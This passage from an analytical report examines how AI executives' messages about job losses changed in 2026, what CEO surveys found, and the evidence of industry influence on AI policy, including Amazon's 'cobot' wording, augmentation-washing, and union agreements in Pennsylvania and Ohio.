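A share sale may have made Altman more careful about his words in May, but it can't account for the wider pattern. Suleyman softened his message without a share sale ahead, and Amodei resumed his warnings even though one was coming. In the same week as Altman's interview, another Anthropic founder, Chris Olah, told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Reuters had reported OpenAI's possible $1 trillion valuation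 the previous October, five months before Altman predicted a painful adjustment.

Fear of voters and regulators is a more plausible explanation for Altman's change of message. In a March 2026 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and only a small share were more excited than concerned. Noahpinion had described the industry's pitch as a promise to put customers and their descendants on welfare forever. It reports that opinion had soured most among political independents, whom both parties want to win over. Senators had proposed studying whether to nationalise AI companies, and the White House was considering whether to vet new models before release.

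Altman's remarks suggest that he had noticed AI's poor public image. In the March speech he acknowledged Donald Trump's warning that AI had a public relations problem. In August he complained that the industry dwelt on extinction and job losses and failed to explain AI's benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*. He wanted it to talk about personal freedom instead. These remarks are better evidence of why he spoke as he did than of what he thought, because a person can change a message for political reasons and also believe the new version.

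Amodei faced the same voters and drew the opposite conclusion. In the June essay he rejected the idea that AI needed "better marketing", and wrote that people worry about AI because they correctly see that the risks are real. Lichtenberg had suggested in May that Anthropic's lawsuit with the Pentagon and its difficulties with regulators might have made optimism useful to him. If so, by June either optimism was no longer useful to him or he had decided that its usefulness didn't matter.

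The last explanation is rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which Noahpinion says had recently overtaken OpenAI in revenue and valuation, though the two are hard to compare. OpenAI could now present itself as the company that helps people while its competitor replaces them. Altman encouraged the comparison when he spoke of a jobs apocalypse that "some of the companies in our space advocate or talk about". The word "advocate" implies that those companies want job losses as well as predict them. Anthropic seems to have felt accused. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), which Anthropic published with Amodei's June essay, includes the sentence "We are not seeking job displacement."

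Rivalry between Altman and Amodei explains their criticism of each other better than it explains their change of view. If they had mainly wanted to stand apart, Amodei would probably not have taken up the optimists' argument on 5 May, around the time Altman was doing the same.

Amodei barely changed his position. Altman changed his, probably because of politics and some real surprise at how unevenly the models performed. The share sale and the rivalry probably affected his wording.

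### What chief executives told pollsters

The companies that buy AI had already become less gloomy about jobs. EY-Parthenon, the consultancy EY's strategy arm, polled 1,200 chief executives of large companies in 21 countries in March and April 2026. EY's *Geopolitics tops the CEO agenda as leaders tighten focus on profitability* (2026) reports that 20 per cent said AI would reduce hiring, down from 46 per cent in 2024, and that 44 per cent were redesigning jobs to combine people and AI. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that, among US chief executives polled by the consultancy KPMG, 9 per cent planned to cut jobs in 2026 because of AI and 55 per cent expected to hire more.

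By contrast, a third poll, by the consultancy Oliver Wyman and the New York Stock Exchange, found that nearly 43 per cent of 415 chief executives expected to put less emphasis on entry-level hiring over the next two years, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. VCPost's *More Companies Looking To Slash Junior Roles* (2026) adds that about a third planned to concentrate on mid-level staff.

These results can all be true because a company can hire more people overall while hiring fewer beginners, which is roughly what the payroll records show. An executive can therefore give a reassuring answer about total hiring without addressing the jobs Amodei warned about.

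The polls measure intentions, and their results depend heavily on the questions asked. EY surveyed its respondents anonymously, which should make them franker, but it used the research and content marketing arm of the Financial Times group to run the survey. EY concluded that the real danger was a skills gap and that companies needed to invest in retraining and "workforce transformation", which consultancies sell. Axios reported in 2025 that all of the scores of chief executives it had talked to were working out how AI could displace workers, and that few would admit it publicly.

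### How a warning can help to sell AI

A prediction that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs is a warning to workers, but it also gives employers an idea of how much they could save. Noahpinion notes that talk of replacing people appeals to corporate customers and investors who hope to eliminate labour costs. Amodei gave his May 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting Claude's abilities. He acknowledged the contradiction and that critics accused him of hype, but he wanted sceptics to ask themselves about the people giving the warnings, "Well, what if they're right?"

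Even his proposed remedy implied an enormous market. He suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue AI companies earn from use of their models, and Axios wrote that this could raise trillions of dollars. Raising even $1 trillion at that rate would require about $33 trillion in such revenue, more than the United States produces in a year.

OpenAI made the same kind of claim when it launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, saying that the model did better than professionals in 44 occupations. This could suggest possible savings to buyers and threatened jobs to employees. Altman later told CNBC that the message could have been clearer.

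Warnings of job losses persuade investors and finance directors that AI tools are worth a great deal, while reassurances make staff more willing to use the tools and give politicians less reason to intervene. A company can benefit from both, so the fact that a statement helps the speaker is weak evidence of whether the speaker means it.

There are good reasons to think some of these leaders believe their warnings. Altman's worries about an idle class predate OpenAI. Amodei has repeated his warning for a year and a half, even when it made his company unpopular, and he has called for taxes on people like himself. Axios also reported that other leading AI executives had expressed the same fear in private, where it could not attract customers.

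Sincere belief doesn't make the forecast accurate, and it hasn't yet cost Anthropic many sales. Proposing a tax costs the company nothing unless a legislature adopts it. Slower deployment would be expensive, and Amodei supports it only conditionally. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) also reports that he thinks the US industry should consider a global pause in AI development if everyone's compliance can be verified, but opposes a pause by the US industry alone. Until other companies and countries agree, Anthropic will keep selling the technology he expects to take the jobs.

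## How much of the story is industry influence?

Sam Altman's change of message in 2026 suggests that company leaders choose their words about jobs partly for political reasons. It is harder to show that such words, or the lobbying that went with them, changed any law. People who speak of industry influence may mean any of four things, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

1. *Shared wording:* officials describe AI in the same terms as companies do. Both may have picked up the terms somewhere else.
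2. *Paid advocacy:* companies pay people to ask for a particular rule. This shows what the companies wanted, but officials may have ignored them or already agreed.
3. *Help with drafting:* officials adopt text or edits that a company or trade group supplied. They might have written something similar anyway.
4. *A different rule:* without the companies' efforts, the rule would have said something else.

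Evidence that lobbying changed a rule is always indirect, because nobody can observe the same negotiation without the lobbyists. The best evidence comes from comparing drafts to see what changed, then finding out who had asked for the change, who else wanted it and what reason officials gave. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a match between a rule and one group's wishes is not enough to show influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites this argument and a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In that study, about two thirds of the passages where an agency cited a public comment came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discuss comments they reject, partly to protect themselves in court.

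Shared wording between companies and officials is the weakest evidence of influence, because habits of thought leave no drafts or invoices and outsiders can rarely trace them to a company. But it could have the largest effect, because lobbyists don't have to argue against a policy that officials never consider.

Regulatory capture is a narrower term than industry influence. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it only when industry influence leads to a policy that goes against the public interest. A company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has therefore influenced them without capturing them. To describe the medical software exemption as capture, one would have to show both that it harms patients and that IBM's lobbying helped bring it about.

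### How companies reach policymakers

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. Most worked in the United States, as congressional staff, academics or employees of think tanks and advocacy groups, and a few worked in Britain or the EU. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

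| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost the United States an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research that depends on companies' computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a model works while publicising its best uses |

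The augmentation narrative fits agenda-setting best, because it affects how officials define the problem. If AI mainly helps workers, the problem is that workers lack the skills to use it. One expert, an AI ethics researcher, made a similar point, complaining that the measures of harm companies prefer can distract from AI's effects on labour markets. The dispute over OpenAI's economic research would be an example of information management if the unnamed sources were right that the company had become reluctant to publish bad news.

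The researchers chose the experts they interviewed partly through referrals and did not contact anyone working at the time for a developer of general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots. The numbers count the interviews that treated a channel as important and don't measure how well the channel works. The study covers US policy on general-purpose AI, while the rules on hiring and medical software mostly concern narrower tools. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured that US policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. They were more concerned about weak rules, or none, than about rules that large companies might use to shut out smaller rivals.

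Companies have more access to officials than other groups do. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. That year, industry also accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission. These figures are evidence of large-scale paid advocacy, but they do not show what officials did afterwards.

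Another theory is that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical information that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues tested this on 2,664 public comments about 40 federal rules and requests for information on AI. They used AI models to identify every source a comment cited, then compared comments of equal length. Universities, government bodies, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

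Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies rely on informal sources, such as websites, and their associations cite legal and government sources to regulators. Similarly, in New York City, BSA and the Chamber of Commerce argued with officials over the definition of software that replaces human judgement. But the study counted sources and did not measure results, and a company with a good lobbyist may not need a well-referenced comment.

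Companies also argue against regulation on grounds unrelated to jobs. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) labelled 100 news articles by the tactics and arguments they described. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15) and appeals to the national interest.

The sample is not typical of AI news. The researchers drew a quarter of the articles from a collection they had built around regulation and capture, and the rest from Reuters coverage around the time of three AI summits. The labels also involved a lot of judgement. The two people who read each article at first chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Still, the results suggest that companies fighting a general AI law rely mostly on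 arguments about growth and competition. The claim that AI only assists people is more useful to them when a rule depends on whether a person makes the decision.

### Amazon's "cobots"

The most direct evidence that a company considered softer words for automation comes from internal documents at Amazon, the second-largest employer in the United States. The New York Times described the documents in October 2025, and Picciano's post *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots* reproduces the article.

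Amazon's robotics team ultimately aimed to automate 75 per cent of the company's operations. It expected automation to let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on every item. Executives also told the board they hoped to keep avoiding new hires while sales doubled by 2033. The Times put the number of people Amazon would then not need to hire at more than 600,000.

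Amazon planned to refit its warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, which had about 4,000 workers, to handle 10 per cent more items with up to 1,200 fewer people. With the full reduction, each remaining worker would account for about 57 per cent more items (1.1/0.7 ≈ 1.57). Amazon planned no layoffs there because it expected to shrink the staff by not replacing people who left.

The documents also show that staff considered avoiding the words "automation" and "AI" in favour of "advanced technology", and calling a robot a "cobot", short for collaborative robot. Some staff working on the Georgia warehouse discussed how to "control the narrative" there by emphasising new jobs for technicians. The company also considered taking part in more parades and toy collections to build an image as a good corporate citizen.

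Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete, reflected one group's views and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It denied insisting that executives avoid certain terms, and said its community work had nothing to do with automation. It also said it planned to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season, but would not say how many of those jobs were permanent. Karen Weise, one of the Times reporters, told Alabama Public Radio (2025) that some of the documents were presentations to the board, which makes it harder to dismiss the automation plans as one team's wishes.

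Weise's answer doesn't settle the question of wording. The report shows that staff considered softer terms while knowing how many jobs were at stake, but not that senior managers approved the idea or that anyone enforced it. The planned audience in Georgia was local officials and residents, and no known law took its wording from these documents.

The headlines also simplified the plan. In a letter to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, the US senator Sanders (2025) repeated the Times's statement that Amazon planned to replace over half a million jobs with robots, though most of those jobs did not exist yet. Fortune (2025) distinguished cutting jobs from not creating them, and quoted an interviewee who thought a hypothetical warehouse with more robots could employ a thousand people or more, because faster processing brings in more orders and robots need repairs. In its own projection for Stone Mountain,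 Amazon was less optimistic about jobs at a single building, though the company says it uses savings from automation to open depots elsewhere.

### Augmentation-washing

Fox and Shorey (2025), in *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation*, use the Amazon documents as their main example of augmentation-washing. The term means describing a system that replaces people, or makes their work harder, as one that helps them. They modelled it on "greenwashing", the use of green branding to hide environmental damage. They compare the staffing plans with public statements, such as Amazon chief technologist Tye Brady's statement that robots should "amplify what our employees can do".

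Two engineers at Northwestern University, Michael Peshkin and Edward Colgate, developed the first cobots in the 1990s to help assembly workers with heavy parts while the workers stayed in control. In January 2000 The Wall Street Journal defined a cobot as a robot "designed to help workers on the job instead of replacing them". Fox and Shorey argue that companies have kept the friendly name for machines that leave people to clear jams, watch for faults and keep up with the machine's pace. Licklider had already written in 1960 that in some automated systems the remaining people were there "more to help than to be helped".

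Some of the evidence comes from fieldwork. In *Stories from the Frontline*, Kang and Fox studied workers at a US waste facility who had to oversee floor-cleaning robots during the pandemic. Shorey visited recycling plants and told the University of Texas's Moody College of Communication that companies were getting to tell the technology's story, rather than the people who work alongside the machines. Such visits can reveal extra work that managers and vendors may not notice, but can't show how common the problem is.

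Other research on cobots has been more favourable. *Boundary Crossings* (2019) found that cobots at three car makers took over some tasks but also strengthened or widened workers' control over their jobs, depending partly on how the workplace was organised. Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, notes that some people dismiss warehouse cobots as a way for managers to tighten control, while others have high hopes for them.

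Fox and Shorey write that Amazon "deliberately sought" to avoid the words, but the Times reported only that staff had considered avoiding them. Their accusation is also harder to prove than greenwashing, because the public claim and the private plan can both be true. A robot may well help each employee at Stone Mountain do more, which is why Amazon would need fewer employees there.

Fox and Shorey want employers who introduce cobots to document the benefits and have workers confirm them. They would judge a machine by injuries, stress and how much control workers have, instead of by how many items it moves. This would expose companies that give a worse job a friendly name. It would do less to prevent job losses, because the 2,800 people left in a refitted warehouse might truthfully report that their work had become safer and easier.

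### Doctors and unions

Groups that did not sell AI also wanted people to describe it as an assistant. The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, passed its first policy on AI in June 2018 and called the subject "augmented intelligence". Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy* says the association chose the term because it better reflects how AI enhances clinical decisions that people make. In the association's announcement, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld said that AI combined with "an irreplaceable human clinician" could do better than either alone.

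The association presented this as a matter of accuracy, not as a way to protect doctors' authority, but the term has that effect. If AI only enhances a doctor's decision, doctors keep the power to decide and the fees that go with it. Section 3060 had already given them a similar role checking medical software's advice. Ehrenfeld's claim about combined performance was also more confident than the evidence now supports, since later trials of diagnosis mostly found that doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone.

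IBM had adopted the language of augmentation 17 months earlier, so the American Medical Association (AMA) may have borrowed it. The AMA's use of the language is therefore only weak evidence that the idea arose separately, but it does provide good evidence that people with no product to sell had their own reasons to spread it.

Unions have tried to turn the prediction that AI will augment workers into an obligation on employers. In January 2024 Pennsylvania began a trial of ChatGPT with 175 state employees. Steve Catanese, the president of SEIU Local 668, a union with about 10,000 members in state jobs, feared for those jobs and asked the state for protection. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026), Governor Josh Shapiro published a letter in March 2025 saying that the state would not adopt AI "with the agenda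 of substituting Commonwealth employees", and the state signed a separate agreement with the union.

The agreement is binding, according to Partnership on AI's *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*. Miller and Conti-Cook (2025), in *Bargaining Victory*, who advised the union, list its main protections:

- It defines a public worker as a person and generative AI as a tool.
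- People must be involved at every step of a process, not only at the end.
- The state must watch for discriminatory effects.
- The agreement has no end date, so it can outlast Shapiro's administration.

The state also set up a group of managers and union members that meets regularly. In its first year, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, members discussed how AI could assist caseworkers, and officials used their suggestions to improve the state's online benefits application system.

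The union got more from the word "tool" than most workers get from a company's promise, because it can enforce a signed agreement. But keeping people involved at every step doesn't guarantee how many people will be employed. Participants in the trial reported saving an average of 95 minutes a day, about a fifth of a 7.5-hour day. If all 10,000 union members saved that much, the state could do the same work with about 2,100 fewer people, and it could get there by leaving posts empty instead of dismissing anyone. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a government short of money might be tempted to spend less on staff. Catanese said the protections were not "fully guaranteed forever" but were more than almost any other public employees had.

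Bus drivers in Ohio won more than a promise that machines will assist them. Axios' *Self-driving buses?* (2024) reports that the Central Ohio Transit Authority can't use self-driving vehicles without the consent of the Transport Workers Union. If the union consents, a qualified member must still be on board. The authority also can't lay off drivers or mechanics, or cut their pay, because of new technology.

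The Transport Workers Union says its own technology task force and local presidents drafted the clause. By the standards used here for companies, the union helped with drafting and almost certainly changed the rule, since few employers would volunteer to give up the choice. But both sides openly negotiate a labour contract, so the comparison with a company lobbying a regulator is limited. Pennsylvania's agreement also came from the union's request, so it is hard to describe the idea of AI as an assistant as purely industry propaganda.

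### Can governments steer AI towards helping workers?

Some of the companies' critics also want AI to complement workers, and they want governments to bring this about. Acemoglu and Johnson propose five kinds of policy:

- *Business models:* give people clear rights over their data and tax digital advertising, so that technology firms have less reason to build products around collecting data and holding attention.
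- *Taxes:* tax hiring and training at the same rate as equipment and software.
- *Workers' voice:* involve workers in how AI develops, and restrict poorly tested systems in high-stakes uses such as hiring, dismissal and surveillance.
- *Research:* spend public money on tools that support human expertise in fields such as education and health care.
- *Government expertise:* set up a group of AI specialists to advise agencies and regulators.

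The tax proposal is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose taxes add 25 per cent to the cost of a worker but only 5 per cent to the cost of software. A worker paid $50,000 then costs the employer $62,500. Software that does the same job is cheaper at any pre-tax price below about $59,500, which is nearly a fifth more than the worker's pay. Equal rates would lower that threshold to $50,000. This would remove an incentive to automate, but it would not save a job that software can do for $5,000.

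Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, doubts that such steering can work. In an essay republished by Asia Times, he argues that society "simply can't mandate the economic value of a technology before it exists". A government can pay for a tool meant to help nurses, but it can't know in advance whether hospitals will use it to employ fewer of them.

His objection is strongest against research funding, where officials have to guess which inventions will help workers. This is hard because even tools that assist the same workers could affect their pay in very different ways, as with the three that Acemoglu and colleagues imagined for aircraft mechanics. The objection is weaker against equal taxes, which don't require anyone to predict what a technology will do, and against limits on AI in hiring and dismissal, which apply to products that already exist.

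Smith is more hopeful about companies' change of message. He suspects that part of it is public relations, but thinks that AI researchers who keep saying AI will augment people may start to believe it and look for ways to make it true. Fox and Shorey expect instead that friendly language will make automation easier to carry out. So far companies have put much effort into agents that work alone, which fits Fox and Shorey's view better. But Smith was writing in 2026 about how research might change, and it would take more than a few months to find out whether it has.

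### Rating the five cases

The evidence of industry influence varies a lot between the laws and policies that used the idea.

| Case | Strongest influence the evidence supports | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Medical software, US | Paid advocacy, possibly help with drafting | The FDA was already leaving much of this software alone |
| Hiring software, New York City | Paid advocacy, possibly help with drafting (two words) | The city had done most of the narrowing before business groups sent their comments |
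| Automated decisions, California | Probably a different rule | The governor and a member of the agency's board pressed for the same change |
| Exemptions from the high-risk rules, EU | Paid advocacy on the AI Act in general | Member governments and Parliament also wanted to exempt software with little effect on decisions |
| Jobs policy, US federal government | Shared wording | Retraining was the usual response to automation decades earlier |

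California gets a higher rating than medical software, even though IBM spent millions of dollars on lobbying. In California, a whole category of software disappeared from later drafts after business groups objected to it. In the medical case, IBM and its allies had tried to influence every version of the law that Congress had, so there is nothing to compare the final text with.

The EU rating could rise if someone found a company's request that matched the exemptions. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described lobbying on other parts of the Act, not on the difference between assisting a decision and making one. Companies wanted a broad exemption for open-source models and a definition of advanced models that would cover fewer of them. Cédric O, a former French minister, lobbied for a provision that would have spared Mistral, the French AI company he had joined.

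Many critics will think the rating for federal jobs policy is too low. Birhane and colleagues quote a coalition of labour, consumer and other groups that says "Big Tech interests" wrote the 2025 AI Action Plan. Companies may have strongly influenced other parts of the plan, but its labour chapter relies on the old remedy of training. Companies also had little to lobby against, since neither Obama's advisers nor Biden's officials had proposed making employers give notice of layoffs caused by AI.
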